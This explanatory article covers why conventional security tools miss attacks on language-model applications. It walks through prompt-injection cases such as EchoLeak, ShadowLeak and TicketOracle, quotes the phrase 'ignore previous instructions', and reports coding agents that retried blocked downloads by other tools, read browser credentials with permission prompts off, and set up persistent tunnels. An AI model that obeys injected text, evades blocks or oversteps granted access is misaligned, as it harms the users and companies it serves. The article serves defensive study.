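# Why conventional firewalls and endpoint security miss attacks on generative AI, and what an AI security layer has to do

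## The security tools a company already has, and how a language-model application works

Generative AI security deals with attacks on software built around large language models, which are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies connect these models to email, databases and programming tools, so a manipulated model can leak records or take actions as well as write something embarrassing. Firewalls, endpoint software and data-loss tools, the usual defences of a company network, judge traffic, files and processes. An attack on a language model often arrives as an ordinary sentence inside a technically valid request. Researchers and vendors therefore propose an AI security layer, meaning controls outside the model that inspect, restrict and record its inputs, outputs and tool calls. (A tool call is a model's request that software perform an action, such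 as sending an email or running a command.)

There is a precedent for adding a security layer. In *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)*, Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues (2026) recall that network firewalls once let through attacks on websites sent in valid web requests, and that the industry responded with a separate firewall for web traffic. They work for NeuralTrust, a security vendor with an interest in the comparison. Whether the comparison with generative AI holds depends on what the existing tools inspect and what criteria they use for blocking.

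An example company has a support assistant, built on a language model, that handles 100,000 inputs a day. It reads customer email, searches a customer database and can send email. The company's developers also run coding agents on their laptops. An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools, and a coding agent has tools to read and change files and run commands. The company owns all the usual security products, so it is well defended by ordinary standards.

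### What the conventional tools inspect

A firewall controls traffic between networks. The simplest kind is the packet filter, which reads the source and destination addresses, the protocol, often the port numbers (which usually indicate the service at each end) and the direction of travel, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2009 *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy*. The filter compares these with its rules and passes or drops the packet without looking at its contents. Rules can also cover outgoing traffic, and a limit on which outside destinations a system may send data to is called an egress control.

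A stateful firewall also keeps track of connections. When a computer inside the network opens a connection that the ruleset permits, the firewall records both addresses, both ports and the status "initiated" in a row of a state table. Once the two machines complete their opening handshake, the firewall changes the status to "established" and lets through later packets that match the row. If an attacker forges a packet with a header marking it as part of an open connection, the firewall finds no matching row and blocks it. The firewall checks whether the connection is genuine but does not examine the text sent over it.

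More advanced firewalls read content. They can block an email with an executable attachment or treat a 1,000-character username as suspicious, and some proxies decrypt traffic, examine it and encrypt it again before passing it on. NIST notes that a firewall works only on traffic it can inspect. If encrypted traffic isn't decrypted for inspection, the firewall can check only the addresses.

A web application firewall (WAF) stands in front of a web server and inspects requests for known attack patterns. Many WAFs can use the OWASP CRS, a free, open-source set of detection rules from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project. OWASP CRS's *Anomaly Scoring* explains that a matching rule only adds points to a running total: 5 for a critical match, 4 for an error, 3 for a warning and 2 for a notice. After the rules have checked the request's headers and body, the WAF blocks the request if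 the total has reached a threshold, which the project recommends setting at 5. The WAF then scores the server's response separately, with a default threshold of 4.

The score measures how closely a request resembles patterns that someone has already written down. A request whose length field contains something other than digits matches one critical rule, scores 5 and is blocked. SQL injection, in which an attacker types fragments of database commands into a form so that the database executes them, has more than 50 rules, and a real attempt can easily score 15 or 20. Rarer attacks may match only one rule, so raising the threshold to 7 would let some of them through. Administrators are still tempted to raise it because harmless requests also match rules. They commonly start a new installation with a threshold as high as 10,000 and lower it as they fix the false alarms.

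Intrusion detection systems apply the same idea across a whole network or computer, and add a second one. NIST's 2007 *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* still explains both methods clearly. Signature-based detection compares each event with a list of known threats. NIST's example is an email with the subject "Free pictures!" and an attachment named freepics.exe. An attacker who renames the file freepics2.exe evades that signature. Anomaly-based detection builds a profile of normal activity over days or weeks, such as web traffic averaging 13 percent of bandwidth during working hours. It raises an alert when activity departs far enough from that profile.

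The second method can catch attacks that nobody has described before. But it also raises alerts over large file transfers for monthly maintenance if none took place during the training period. If the profile of normal activity adjusts itself over time, an attacker can increase malicious activity slowly enough for the profile to include it. According to NIST, no setting eliminates both missed attacks and false alarms. Reducing missed attacks usually increases false alarms.

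Endpoint detection and response (EDR) inspects activity on the computer itself. *After the Breach* (Rao, 2024), a survey of incident response, describes how the software records processes, files and network connections and matches them against a database of rules. According to *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026), the record of a process includes the process that started it, the full command line, the program's signer and a hash, which is a fingerprint of the program file. Microsoft states that Defender for Endpoint also collects user logins and changes to files and to the registry, the Windows settings database, and keeps the information for six months. But Microsoft does not intend the product as a log of every operation, and the sensor throttles repeated identical events, so a missing record does not prove that an action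 never happened.

Much of the evidence lies in which program started which. Microsoft's *Attack surface reduction rules reference* includes a rule that stops Word, Excel and the other Office programs from starting other processes, because malware hidden in documents commonly uses Office to launch its next stage. Another rule keeps programs from reading the memory of the Windows component that authenticates users, where attackers look for passwords. These rules can work without analysing the document or inferring intent, because the behaviour is unusual enough for the program involved. They can also block legitimate software, since Microsoft acknowledges that some business applications have Office open a command prompt.

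Data loss prevention (DLP) tools look for sensitive data leaving an organisation. Microsoft says its Purview product searches for keywords and for text patterns written as regular expressions, such as the digits and hyphens of a Social Security number. It also runs validation functions, looks for supporting matches near the first one, and uses machine learning. A typical condition is an email containing 95 Social Security numbers sent to someone outside the company. Depending on the policy, Purview then warns the sender, blocks the email unless the sender writes a justification, or blocks it with no option to override.

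DLP has begun to cover AI. Purview policies can apply to Microsoft's Copilot assistant and, in preview, to data that employees send over the web to ChatGPT, Gemini or DeepSeek. This mainly helps prevent staff from pasting secrets into another company's chatbot. The example company's risk is that its own assistant could reveal sensitive data in replies to outsiders. Those replies are emails, so a DLP policy on outgoing mail could still stop one that contains a column of card numbers.

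All these products write logs, and most large companies send the logs to a security information and event management (SIEM) platform, which collects, centralises and analyses log data for security purposes (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025). A SIEM can connect a strange login on one machine with an unusual process on another, but a person then has to investigate. Rao reports that nearly 70 percent of organisations struggle to keep up with the alerts from their EDR systems, and cites work by Uetz and colleagues in which simple tactics evaded nearly half of current SIEM rules.

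Any new source of alerts adds to that queue. Suppose the example company adds a detector, meaning a rule, classifier or model that scores text for signs of attack. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless items it flags, is 1 percent. If nearly all of the day's 100,000 inputs are harmless, the detector flags about 1,000 harmless ones. At 15 minutes each, Rao's example of an analyst's time budget, reviewing them would take 250 hours a day.

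### How the support assistant works

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words that software has converted into numbers. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply.

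A developer who builds an application on such a model is mostly deciding what goes into the sequence. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions ("answer questions about orders, be polite, never discuss other customers"), usually comes first, followed by the user's input. Many applications also use retrieval, in which software searches a store of documents for passages related to the question and adds the best matches, so that the assistant can answer from this month's refund policy, for example. The results of earlier tool calls also go into the sequence. Special tokens mark where one part stops and the next begins, but they are part of the same sequence, and the model has only learned to treat them as cues.

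When a customer writes to ask where an order is, the assistant goes through these steps:

1. The application joins the system prompt and the text of the email into one sequence and sends it to the model. The model often runs at an outside provider, behind an API (application programming interface), the channel through which one program calls another.
2. The model produces text in an agreed format that names the database tool and gives the order number to search for. This text is the tool call.
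3. The application's code reads the tool call, runs the search under the application's own database account and appends the result to the sequence.
4. The model runs again on the longer sequence and produces a second tool call, this time for the email tool, with an address and a message.
5. The application passes both to the mail server, which sends the message.

In other applications the last step is simpler, and the software displays the reply on a screen.

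In all of these steps, the model only produced text. Conventional software ran the search and sent the message, using valid credentials, based on the model's output. The model's input included the customer's email, so a stranger's words can affect which query runs on the database and where a message goes. Retrieved documents and tool results have the same influence, so Vendrell Farreny and colleagues class tool output as untrusted input, just like what a user types.

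Coding agents run the same loop for many more turns. The source files, error messages and web pages that an agent reads all enter its sequence, and its commands typically run on the developer's laptop with the developer's permissions.

### Three families of attack

Prompt manipulation means using text to make a model produce output or tool calls that its provider, developer or user does not want. It includes prompt injection and jailbreaking.

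In training-data extraction, an attacker queries a model to make it reproduce text it memorised in training. That text could include customers' details if a company has trained the model on its own support records.

Misuse of model APIs means using technically valid access to a model in ways its owner has not allowed. Someone with a stolen key can run up the key owner's bill. A paying customer can collect the model's answers to train another model, a practice called distillation, which is misuse if the provider's terms forbid it.

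OWASP's list of the ten main risks to language-model applications uses narrower categories. In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) match each entry to older weaknesses in web software. They match prompt injection, the first entry, to "confused deputy" attacks, in which someone without authority gets a program that has it to act on their behalf. This fits the support assistant, which can search the customer database when the people who write to it cannot. The second entry, disclosure of sensitive information, includes training-data extraction and other leaks, and the tenth, "unbounded consumption", includes running up costs. Some entries, such as compromised software components and misinformation, fall outside all three families.

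Prompt injection and jailbreaking are different attacks, though people often use the terms interchangeably. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and uses a prompt that gets the model to produce something its safety rules forbid, such as instructions for making a weapon. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's, and the user may well be the victim. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the text in content the model reads, such as an email, a web page or a tool result, and needs no access to the application.

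The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives an example from recruitment in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. An employer uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements, and one candidate hides text in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The model may follow the hidden instruction because it has no separate channel for instructions. The NCSC writes that there is "only the 'next token'". Approving a CV breaks no safety rule, and neither does looking up a customer's record or sending an email, both of which the support assistant does all day at its developer's request. A model that reliably refuses to explain how to build a bomb could therefore still email one customer's address to another.

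## Check what network defences see when text carries the attack

Suppose a stranger emails the example company's support assistant from a webmail account. The stranger asks about a late parcel, then, in a second paragraph worded like a routine office request, asks for the delivery details of another customer's order and gives an address to send them to. The email has no attachments or links. If the assistant complies, it sends a customer's home address to someone with no right to it.

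### The email's route through the company

The email first passes through the mail filter, which checks the sender's reputation, links, attachments and wording typical of spam or fraud. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) assumes that the mail system delivers the message in a similar attack, because it is only text and carries no malware. A phishing filter might catch a clumsy version, but one strict enough to stop this email would also stop some real customers' requests to look up an order and send the details somewhere.

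An outside mail server connects to the company's mail server on the usual port. The application then opens an encrypted connection to the model's provider and sends the email's text as part of the prompt. The firewall's rules permit both connections, and a harmless email produces the same two.

The WAF doesn't receive the email, because it sits in front of the web server and email arrives by another route. If the attacker pasted the same words into a contact form on the company's website, the WAF would inspect them and probably score them 0, since its rules look for patterns such as fragments of database commands. An administrator could add rules for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". David C, the NCSC technical director who wrote *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, is wary of such lists because an attacker can rephrase in endless ways.

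The DLP tool is the last control that could stop the attack. The assistant has searched the database under the application's own account, and its reply is leaving through the mail server with one name, one postal address and one order number. A rule that looks for 95 Social Security numbers doesn't match the reply, and a rule that blocks any postal address would stop the assistant from doing its job. The reply is wrong only because the recipient isn't the customer who placed the order. To check that, software needs the order record, which the application has and the DLP tool normally doesn't.

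These tools miss the attack for two reasons. The mail filter and the DLP tool scan the text, but nothing in the wording distinguishes it from normal business text. The WAF and the firewall can't read the text at all, because the traffic never passes through the WAF and encryption hides the prompt inside the packets the firewall handles.

What the company needs to buy or build depends on why the tool missed the attack. If the tool reads the text but can't detect the attack in it, the company can add a detector that analyses meaning, or a check that uses facts the tool lacks, such as who placed the order. If the traffic never passes through the tool, improving its detection won't help, so the company has to put a control somewhere else or get records from whoever carries the traffic.

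### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Web developers faced a similar problem with SQL injection, which they can now reliably prevent. In December 2025 David C argued that prompt injection has no equivalent fix, because parameterised queries stop SQL injection by separating data from instructions, and a language model makes no such separation. He concluded that developers can reduce the risk of prompt injection but may never remove it.

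The first premise depends on how a database handles a query. A careless program pastes whatever the customer typed as an order number into a line of SQL, the language of database commands. If the customer typed SQL, the database executes it. With a parameterised query, the program gives the database a command with an empty slot and supplies the customer's text separately, as the value for that slot. The database can't interpret the text as part of the command, whatever it contains. This fits the history of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, more than a decade after its discovery, and which David C says is now rare on websites.

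However, parameterised queries prevent SQL injection only if the developer writes the command. Some applications have the model write the SQL, based on the customer's question. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, point out that parameterised queries are then insufficient, because the attacker's words can shape the command as well as the values in it. They describe work by Pedro and colleagues in which a plain-English request for the contents of the users table led the model to write a valid query for the whole table. A language model can therefore bring SQL injection back to an application that had eliminated it.

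The second premise, that a language model doesn't separate data from instructions, follows from the model processing both as a single sequence of tokens. A common reply is that developers can train models to rank instructions, so that the system prompt outranks anything in an email that looks like an instruction. David C lists this training among the current lines of research, but says it adds a distinction to a technology that doesn't inherently have one.

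Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's experiments, from April 2026, partly support both sides. They built TicketOracle, a concert-ticket site whose assistant had one tool, for fetching web addresses. In one scenario, they planted a concert review containing instructions for the assistant to fetch a private list of users, then had an innocent user ask about the concert. They tried this ten times on each of seven models. Llama 3.3 70B leaked the list six times and GPT-oss 120B five times. The other five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, never leaked it.

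The researchers then added a list of permitted addresses to the system prompt, with an instruction to refuse all others. The planted review claimed the list had been extended. GPT-oss's leaks fell from five to none, but Llama's rose from six to ten.

Some models resist instructions in retrieved text much better than others, and training is a plausible reason. But ten failed attempts are weak evidence of safety. If an attack worked a quarter of the time, ten independent attempts would all fail about 6 percent of the time. These attempts weren't independent, because each set of ten took place in a single conversation. The researchers also didn't tune their prompts to beat the models that resisted. Unlike a parameterised query, which prevents any value typed into its slot from running as SQL, a well-trained model only lowers the attack success rate, and an attacker can keep trying new wordings.

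Unlike an order number in an SQL query, which should never act as a command, a customer's email is supposed to get the assistant to do things. "Please check where my parcel is" comes from a stranger, but it is also the kind of instruction the assistant is there to follow. Even a model with a separate, protected channel for its developer's instructions would still have to decide which requests in the email to carry out.

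David C's "may never" seems about right, but it rests on how current models work, and somebody could design a different kind. As of June 2026, according to OWASP contributor Ariel Fogel, no reliable mechanism enforced privilege boundaries between system prompts, users' queries and retrieved content (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

The conclusion is also about the model, and an application built around it could still be safe. David C recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and limiting its actions with ordinary software, for instance by cutting its privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. He suggests assuming that an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. For the support assistant, that means assuming a stranger can search the customer database and send email from the company's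 account. He says a language model may be the wrong choice if a company can't accept the risk that remains after it has added its safeguards.

### EchoLeak: five decisions to trust

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mailboxes, files and Teams chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that an outsider could extract this data by sending one email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that "zero-click" means the victim didn't have to click anything. The victim only had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email.

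The attack got through because Microsoft's systems made five decisions to trust something:

1. The mail system accepted a plain-text email from an outside sender.
2. A classifier that Microsoft had trained to detect prompt injection passed the email. The text addressed its requests to the human recipient and never mentioned AI.
3. Copilot retrieved the email and put it in the same sequence as the company's internal data. The email asked for the most sensitive information there, and the model wrote that information into a web address.
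4. An output filter, which removed links to outside sites, left this address in the reply because it recognised only some of the ways to write a link. The address was for an image, which a browser loads without a click.
5. The browser would load images only from a list of approved domains. One of them belonged to Teams and ran a service that fetched other web pages on request. That service passed the address, with the stolen data in it, to the attacker's server.

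Some of these were ordinary software flaws, which a developer can fix by extending the link filter to cover the rest of the link syntax and by stopping an approved domain from fetching pages for strangers. The classifier's mistake is harder to fix. Ravia writes that good collections of real prompt injections for training such classifiers are scarce, and that a reader could easily take this email's instructions as meant for an employee. No check failed at the third step, because the design let an outsider's email draw on internal data, which Ravia calls an "LLM scope violation".

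Little in the traffic would have alerted a customer's own tools. The employee's browser made an encrypted connection to a Microsoft domain that any company using Teams has to allow. A proxy that decrypted the traffic could have read the full address, but it would still have needed a rule to recognise the secret in it. Reddy and Gujral expect that a strict limit on where images may load from would have stopped the leak, but that monitoring outgoing traffic for personal data would not. Their assessment is theoretical, since they worked from public accounts and didn't reproduce the attack. Ravia knew of no setting a customer's administrator could have used to prevent the attack.

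Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers in May 2025, with no action needed from customers. Aim Labs and Microsoft disclosed it on 11 June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711. The public vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists two severity scores, 9.3 out of 10 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from the US National Vulnerability Database. The two assessments differ on whether the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component and whether an attacker could also alter data. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none", and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

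Similar leaks have kept appearing. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) described a possible one-click data theft in June 2026. On 3 December 2026, Aim's former research team, now at Cato Networks, published three more zero-click attacks on Copilot, described in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). These attacks sent data out through an image address, a link to a saved file, and code. According to Copilot's documentation, the isolated sandbox where it runs code would block outgoing traffic, but the block failed. Microsoft had patched all three by 15 November, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), and the researchers knew of no exploitation. As one would expect from David C's argument, each patch closes a particular way out, but none gives the model a boundary between data and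 instructions.

### ShadowLeak: a leak from someone else's network

In EchoLeak, the employee's browser sent a request over the company's network, but in an attack that the security vendor Radware found in 2025, none of the outgoing data crossed the company's network.

Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) describes an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which a user could connect to a Gmail account and also let browse the web. The attacker sent an email that looked normal to a person but contained instructions in tiny or white-on-white text, and the mail system delivered it. When the employee later asked the agent to summarise the day's email, the agent had permission to read the mailbox, so it read the hidden text too and treated the instructions as part of its task. It then requested an attacker-controlled web address containing names and other private details from the mailbox, and OpenAI's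 systems allowed the request. A simple version of the attack worked in about half of Radware's runs, and a reworded one worked considerably more often.

The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the request left from there. If Google hosts a company's mail, even the traffic from reading the mailbox runs between Google and OpenAI. The company's firewall could at most have recorded an employee using ChatGPT, which the company had approved. A perfect blocklist or a DLP tool that recognised every secret would have made no difference, because the data never passed through either control.

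Radware reported the attack to OpenAI on 18 June 2025. According to Paganini's *ShadowLeak*, OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling Radware and marked it as resolved on 3 September. Radware published its account on 18 September. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack* quotes Radware's belief that "a fairly large threat surface" remained undiscovered. Neither article gives a severity score or reports any victims.

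A customer could have prevented the attack by leaving the mailbox unconnected, or by keeping web browsing away from an agent that reads private email, so Radware, which sells protection for AI agents, overstates its case in calling the attack "impossible to prevent". Radware itself recommends separate permissions for reading and acting, a log of every action the agent takes, and software that strips hidden text from email before it reaches a model. But once the customer had connected the mailbox and turned on browsing, only OpenAI could have blocked the outgoing request.

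In such cases, it matters where the tool runs. The support assistant's model runs at an outside provider, but its database search and email tool run in the company's own application, so the stolen address in the opening example leaves through the company's mail server. If the developers switched on a web-browsing tool hosted by the provider, its requests would leave from the provider's network instead.

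### What network tools still do well

An egress control only compares a request's destination with a list, so it doesn't have to understand the text that set off the request. This makes it useful against a manipulated model, as TicketOracle helps to show. The site had an administrative interface that accepted connections only from its own server. An outsider couldn't reach it, but the assistant could because it ran on that server. Getting a server to make requests that an attacker can't make directly is a classic web attack called server-side request forgery.

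Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian typed four versions of the attack into the chat, asking the assistant to probe for running services, read users' records, make an unauthorised change (such as deleting a user) through an address that returned a confirmation, or make one through an address that returned an empty response. Llama 3.3 carried out all 40 attempts. Gemini 3 Pro Preview refused every probe but made the unauthorised change all ten times when the address returned a confirmation. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused everything.

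A rule at the network level would apply equally to all seven models. The researchers recommend blocking every destination by default and allowing only the few the application needs, though they didn't test this. But a request from a server to itself never crosses the company's firewall, so in TicketOracle's case the block belongs in the server's own packet filter or in the code of the tool that fetches addresses.

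The support assistant needs to reach the model's provider, the customer database and the mail server. If the firewall blocks everything else, an email telling the assistant to send data to an attacker's website will fail, whatever its wording. Data can still leave through a permitted destination that passes it on, as the Teams service did in EchoLeak. The company's mail server also does this, because it delivers messages to anyone, so an egress control would not have stopped the customer's home address from leaving by email.

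Rate limits can reduce the damage from that kind of leak. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recount a public report about a shop's chatbot that looked up any order number a visitor gave it and never checked whose order it was. The chatbot had no rate limit, and each number was a fixed prefix followed by six digits, so an attacker could try them one after another and collect email addresses and shipping details. At ten lookups an hour, a single visitor would need more than eleven years to try all million combinations. The limit has to count lookups rather than messages, because the attacker also got details for several orders with one message. An attacker with many accounts can go faster, and even a slow one gets the first few records. To stop the leak, the application has to check that the person asking owns the order.

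Pattern matching also remains somewhat useful, because a manipulated model often produces an attack that security tools already recognise. In a 2024 case involving DeepSeek's chatbot, a prompt led the model to write a script in its reply, and the chat page ran it in the user's browser. The long-standing remedy in web development is to encode text so that the browser displays it instead of running it. Radware notes that attacks written in SQL or as operating-system commands follow a limited set of patterns, whereas a prompt can express the same intention in endless ways. A filter is therefore more likely to catch an attack after the model has turned the prompt into code.

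A WAF at the edge of a company's website still blocks ordinary attacks on the site, and some vendors now add AI detection to it. A second WAF in front of the company's internal APIs could inspect the requests that the assistant's tools send, and might catch an injected command that arrived as plain English. It would probably let through a query for the whole users table, because that query is valid SQL and needn't contain any attack pattern. To stop the query from succeeding, the company has to restrict the assistant's database account to the records the assistant needs.

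## Check what endpoint security sees when an AI agent acts on a computer

A developer at the example company asks the coding agent on her laptop how to configure a software library. The agent fetches the library's documentation. The page contains hidden instructions to read the project's .env file, where developers keep settings and often passwords, and to post the contents to an outside web address. Microsoft uses much the same example to explain the main threat to agents on employees' computers. If the agent complies, the laptop's EDR software can record a program signed by a well-known vendor, the shell it started, the command the shell ran and the connection that followed.

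The record would look nearly the same if the developer had asked the agent to upload a settings file to a test server. The two cases differ only in the hidden text, which the process record doesn't contain. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how Uber monitors its employees' agents, gives the example of a developer who asks an agent to summarize a ticket in Jira, a program for tracking work. The agent responds by reading her SSH keys, which are credentials for logging in to other machines, and making a web request. Anyone who knows what she asked for can tell that something has gone wrong, but an analyst with only the process record sees a development tool reading a developer's keys.

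A rule like the one that stops Word from starting other programs wouldn't work for a coding agent, which has to run shells, install packages and call outside services to be useful. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) argues that behaviour alone can't separate agents from ordinary software on a developer's workstation, let alone good agents from bad ones. And if an agent runs in a virtual machine, a container or WSL (the Linux environment inside Windows), its processes and connections are invisible from the host computer.

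### A week of alerts from Sophos

Agents do set off endpoint rules, often the serious ones. *When AI agents look like attackers*, by the endpoint protection vendor Sophos, covers seven days of Windows telemetry from June 2026. Sophos looked at cases where a rule had blocked an action attempted by an AI agent or a program it started, and grouped them by the attacker's aim that each rule was written to detect. Measured by unique machines, credential access made up 56.2 percent of these hits and execution 28.8 percent. Another 4.1 percent came from a Sophos feature that had stopped agents from running little-known programs, none of which appeared malicious.

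The credential-access rule that fired most often accounted for 42.6 percent of the hits in that category. It fires when a process uses Windows' built-in data protection function to decrypt a browser's saved passwords and cookies. GStack, a popular add-on for coding agents, has a browsing skill that does this so that the agent can operate a browser for its user. Sophos considers the case it examined almost certainly benign, but still thinks the rule was right to fire.

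In another case, which is harder to dismiss as harmless, Claude Code closed the running browser, then started a Python script that read the browser's credential stores. It also listed the logins held in Windows Credential Manager. Its permission prompts were turned off, so nobody had to approve any of this.

OpenAI's Codex was trying to install Python. It first tried to download the genuine installer from python.org with certutil, a Windows certificate tool that can also fetch files, and Sophos's software blocked it. Codex tried several variations over the next ten minutes, and the software blocked those too. It then switched to bitsadmin, another built-in download tool, and a different rule blocked that. Attackers favour both tools, and Sophos points out that switching methods after a block used to distinguish a live intruder from a simple script, but harmless agents now do it routinely.

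Sophos also has silent rules, which record an action without blocking it. Evasion made up 38.5 percent of hits on these rules, and command and control, the traffic through which an attacker directs a compromised machine, made up 34.0 percent. An agent's ordinary network calls can resemble command-and-control traffic. Some malware also uses a model provider's API as its command channel, so its traffic can look like an agent's.

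These percentages are shares of alerts, and Sophos doesn't report how many of its customers' machines ran agents, so readers can't work out how often Claude Code sets off a rule or whether Codex does so more often. The mix also depends on which rules Sophos has written, and another vendor's customers might see something quite different. Sophos says that "the trend line is clear", but seven days of data can't support that, and it also calls the study a first pass and says the shift is not yet large. None of its worked examples is a confirmed hijacking, so the study doesn't show whether a hijacked agent would set off different alerts from one doing useful work.

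### Why exempting agents opens a gap

An analyst who has closed the same browser-credential alert forty times will want to exempt the agent from the rule. The simplest exemption, which covers everything that claude.exe or cursor.exe starts, also covers the commands of an attacker who gets the agent to act by planting text on a web page. The attacker doesn't have to forge a signature or tamper with software. The Hacker News, reporting on the Sophos study, mentions a demonstration in which researchers used poisoned inputs to make a coding agent run an attacker's code, a method that can get past EDR because the agent works inside the user's trusted session.

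Without the exemption, EDR might well have stopped the theft. A rule against decrypting browser passwords works equally well on an intruder, a hijacked agent and a useful agent that has gone too far. The rule can't distinguish between them, so it also blocks some legitimate work, but that seems acceptable for actions a company never wants an agent to take.

This is a bad time to give up behavioural rules. The Hacker News cites a CrowdStrike report that 82 percent of detections in 2025 involved no malware, because attackers used valid credentials and trusted tools. An EDR product that ignores what an agent does can only check files, and most of those intrusions had no malicious file to find.

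Sophos recommends tuning some rules for known agents and leaving others unchanged. According to The Hacker News, a company can usually narrow a rule that fires on oddly formatted PowerShell or repeated downloads by the agent's parent process, its working folder or the reputation of the download site. Parent process is the weakest of these on its own, for the reason above. An exemption for Codex downloading from python.org would have prevented the false alarm, and the rule would still have blocked a download from an unknown site.

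Credential rules should stay on. At the example company, keeping them on may cause GStack's browsing skill to fail on some laptops, and developers will complain. The company can also use managed settings to disable the mode in which Claude Code skips its permission prompts. Running the agent in a sandbox or under an account with fewer permissions would keep it away from the credentials altogether.

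### The Mac with a tunnel to the internet

An investigation in July 2026 gives a better picture of what endpoint data can do. Analysts at Elastic, another endpoint security vendor, arrived at the same developer's Mac by two routes. One began with the bad reputation of a domain that a process under Claude Code had contacted. The other began with a group of behaviour alerts, including one called "Persistence via GenAI Tool". From the endpoint records they reconstructed the session of 23 July:

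1. Claude Code was running with options that bypass permission prompts.
2. A shell under it repeatedly tried the login page at a temporary public web address until the page responded. It then sent a username and password and downloaded a summary of spending.
3. The session started a Cloudflare program that publishes a service on the laptop to the internet. The laptop opens this connection, known as a tunnel, from the inside, so a firewall that blocks incoming traffic doesn't prevent it.
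4. The session installed LaunchAgents, which are macOS settings files that start programs automatically. They kept the tunnel running after a logout or restart, and one of them checked every 60 seconds that the public address still worked.

This looks a lot like the work of an intruder who has stolen a password and is setting up a way back in, and status messages in Cyrillic made it look more suspicious. It also looks like the work of a developer who wanted to reach a private dashboard from elsewhere and had the agent set up and test the connection. Elastic couldn't tell which it was from the evidence it had.

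The alerts were useful even if the activity was innocent, because somebody had exposed an internal application to the internet and left its password in the command record. No single rule covered the whole sequence, so the analysts had to combine network alerts, process ancestry and new startup files. They also found that the endpoint software had been flagging tunnel and VPN programs on the Mac since 20 July, three days before the main session. Elastic advises security teams not to close such alerts automatically just because the parent process is Claude or Cursor, and to record both explanations when the evidence supports both.

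In a separate case that Elastic reviewed, endpoint controls blocked an agent session in Cursor that tried to dump decrypted entries from the keychain, where macOS stores passwords. The agent was looking for access tokens to other services. But Claude Code also reads its own login token from the keychain, which its documentation describes as normal. Blocking every keychain read would stop it from logging in, so a rule has to consider what the agent is requesting.

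### Recovering the prompt

The developer's instructions to Claude Code would probably have settled the question on Elastic's Mac. Coding agents often save their conversations on the computer, and Li and colleagues built a sensor at Uber that reads them. Once an hour, it goes through the local files of Cursor, Cline and Claude Code and reassembles each session, including the user's prompt, the agent's reasoning, the tool calls and their results. A model then screens every event using little compute and passes anything suspicious to a second, slower model that can look up the tool's source code and company policy.

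The sensor has run on more than 7,200 of Uber's computers. In a benchmark of 302 tasks, the system detected 67 percent of the 42 attacks and flagged none of the 260 harmless tasks. Having no false alarms in 260 tasks is a good result, but a system with a true false-positive rate of about 1 percent could also achieve it. Uber's system handles more than 10,000 sessions a day, so if real sessions resembled the benchmark, a 1 percent rate would mean more than 100 false alarms daily.

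*AgentSight* (2025) describes a way to collect an agent's prompts and replies as it works, by reading them inside the computer at the point where the software encrypts or decrypts them. The method links this text to system activity by following the tree of processes that the agent started, looking for actions that happen soon after a reply, and searching commands for file names or web addresses that also appeared in the reply.

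Records like these help an analyst reconstruct an attack, but an hourly sensor can't stop an agent that can send out a password file in seconds. Uber uses inline hooks to block serious credential leaks.

### How agent hooks work

A hook is a defined point in an agent's loop where outside software can inspect what the agent is doing and stop it. The agent's maker has to build the hooks in, and Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI both have them. Shteinberg (2026), in *The next frontier in endpoint security*, announced in June that Microsoft Defender would use them to block malicious agent activity on the device, which Microsoft calls runtime protection. With the poisoned documentation page, it works as follows:

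1. **User prompt.** The developer submits her question, and Claude Code passes it to Defender, which scans it for prompt injection. Her question is harmless.
2. **Planned tool call.** The model produces a tool call to fetch the documentation page. Defender inspects the call before the agent carries it out. Fetching documentation is ordinary work, so the agent goes ahead.
3. **Tool response.** The page comes back, and Defender scans its text, including the part hidden from human readers. If it detects the injected instruction, it blocks the agent from acting on it, and the .env file stays on the laptop.

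If Defender misses the instruction at the third step, it may still catch the attack when the model next calls a tool to read the file or send it somewhere, because Defender also inspects that call before it runs.

*Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint*, a practitioner's guide to the feature, explains that hooks allow inspection before a risky action becomes a normal operating-system event, so inspection happens earlier than with EDR. Defender also receives the unencrypted text, which neither the company's firewall nor its process records provide.

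The guide treats hooks as an addition to EDR, not a replacement, which seems right because Defender checks the loop only at these points. Suppose an attacker has altered a test script in a project and the developer asks her agent to run the tests. The planned tool call contains only the command to run the tests, so it may look harmless at the hook, and EDR then has to catch whatever the script does.

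Defender also classifies text, and it can make mistakes, as Copilot's classifier did with the EchoLeak email. Microsoft's description of runtime protection gives no detection or false-positive rate, so a company has to test the feature on its own developers' work.

### Audit mode, block mode and the agents left out

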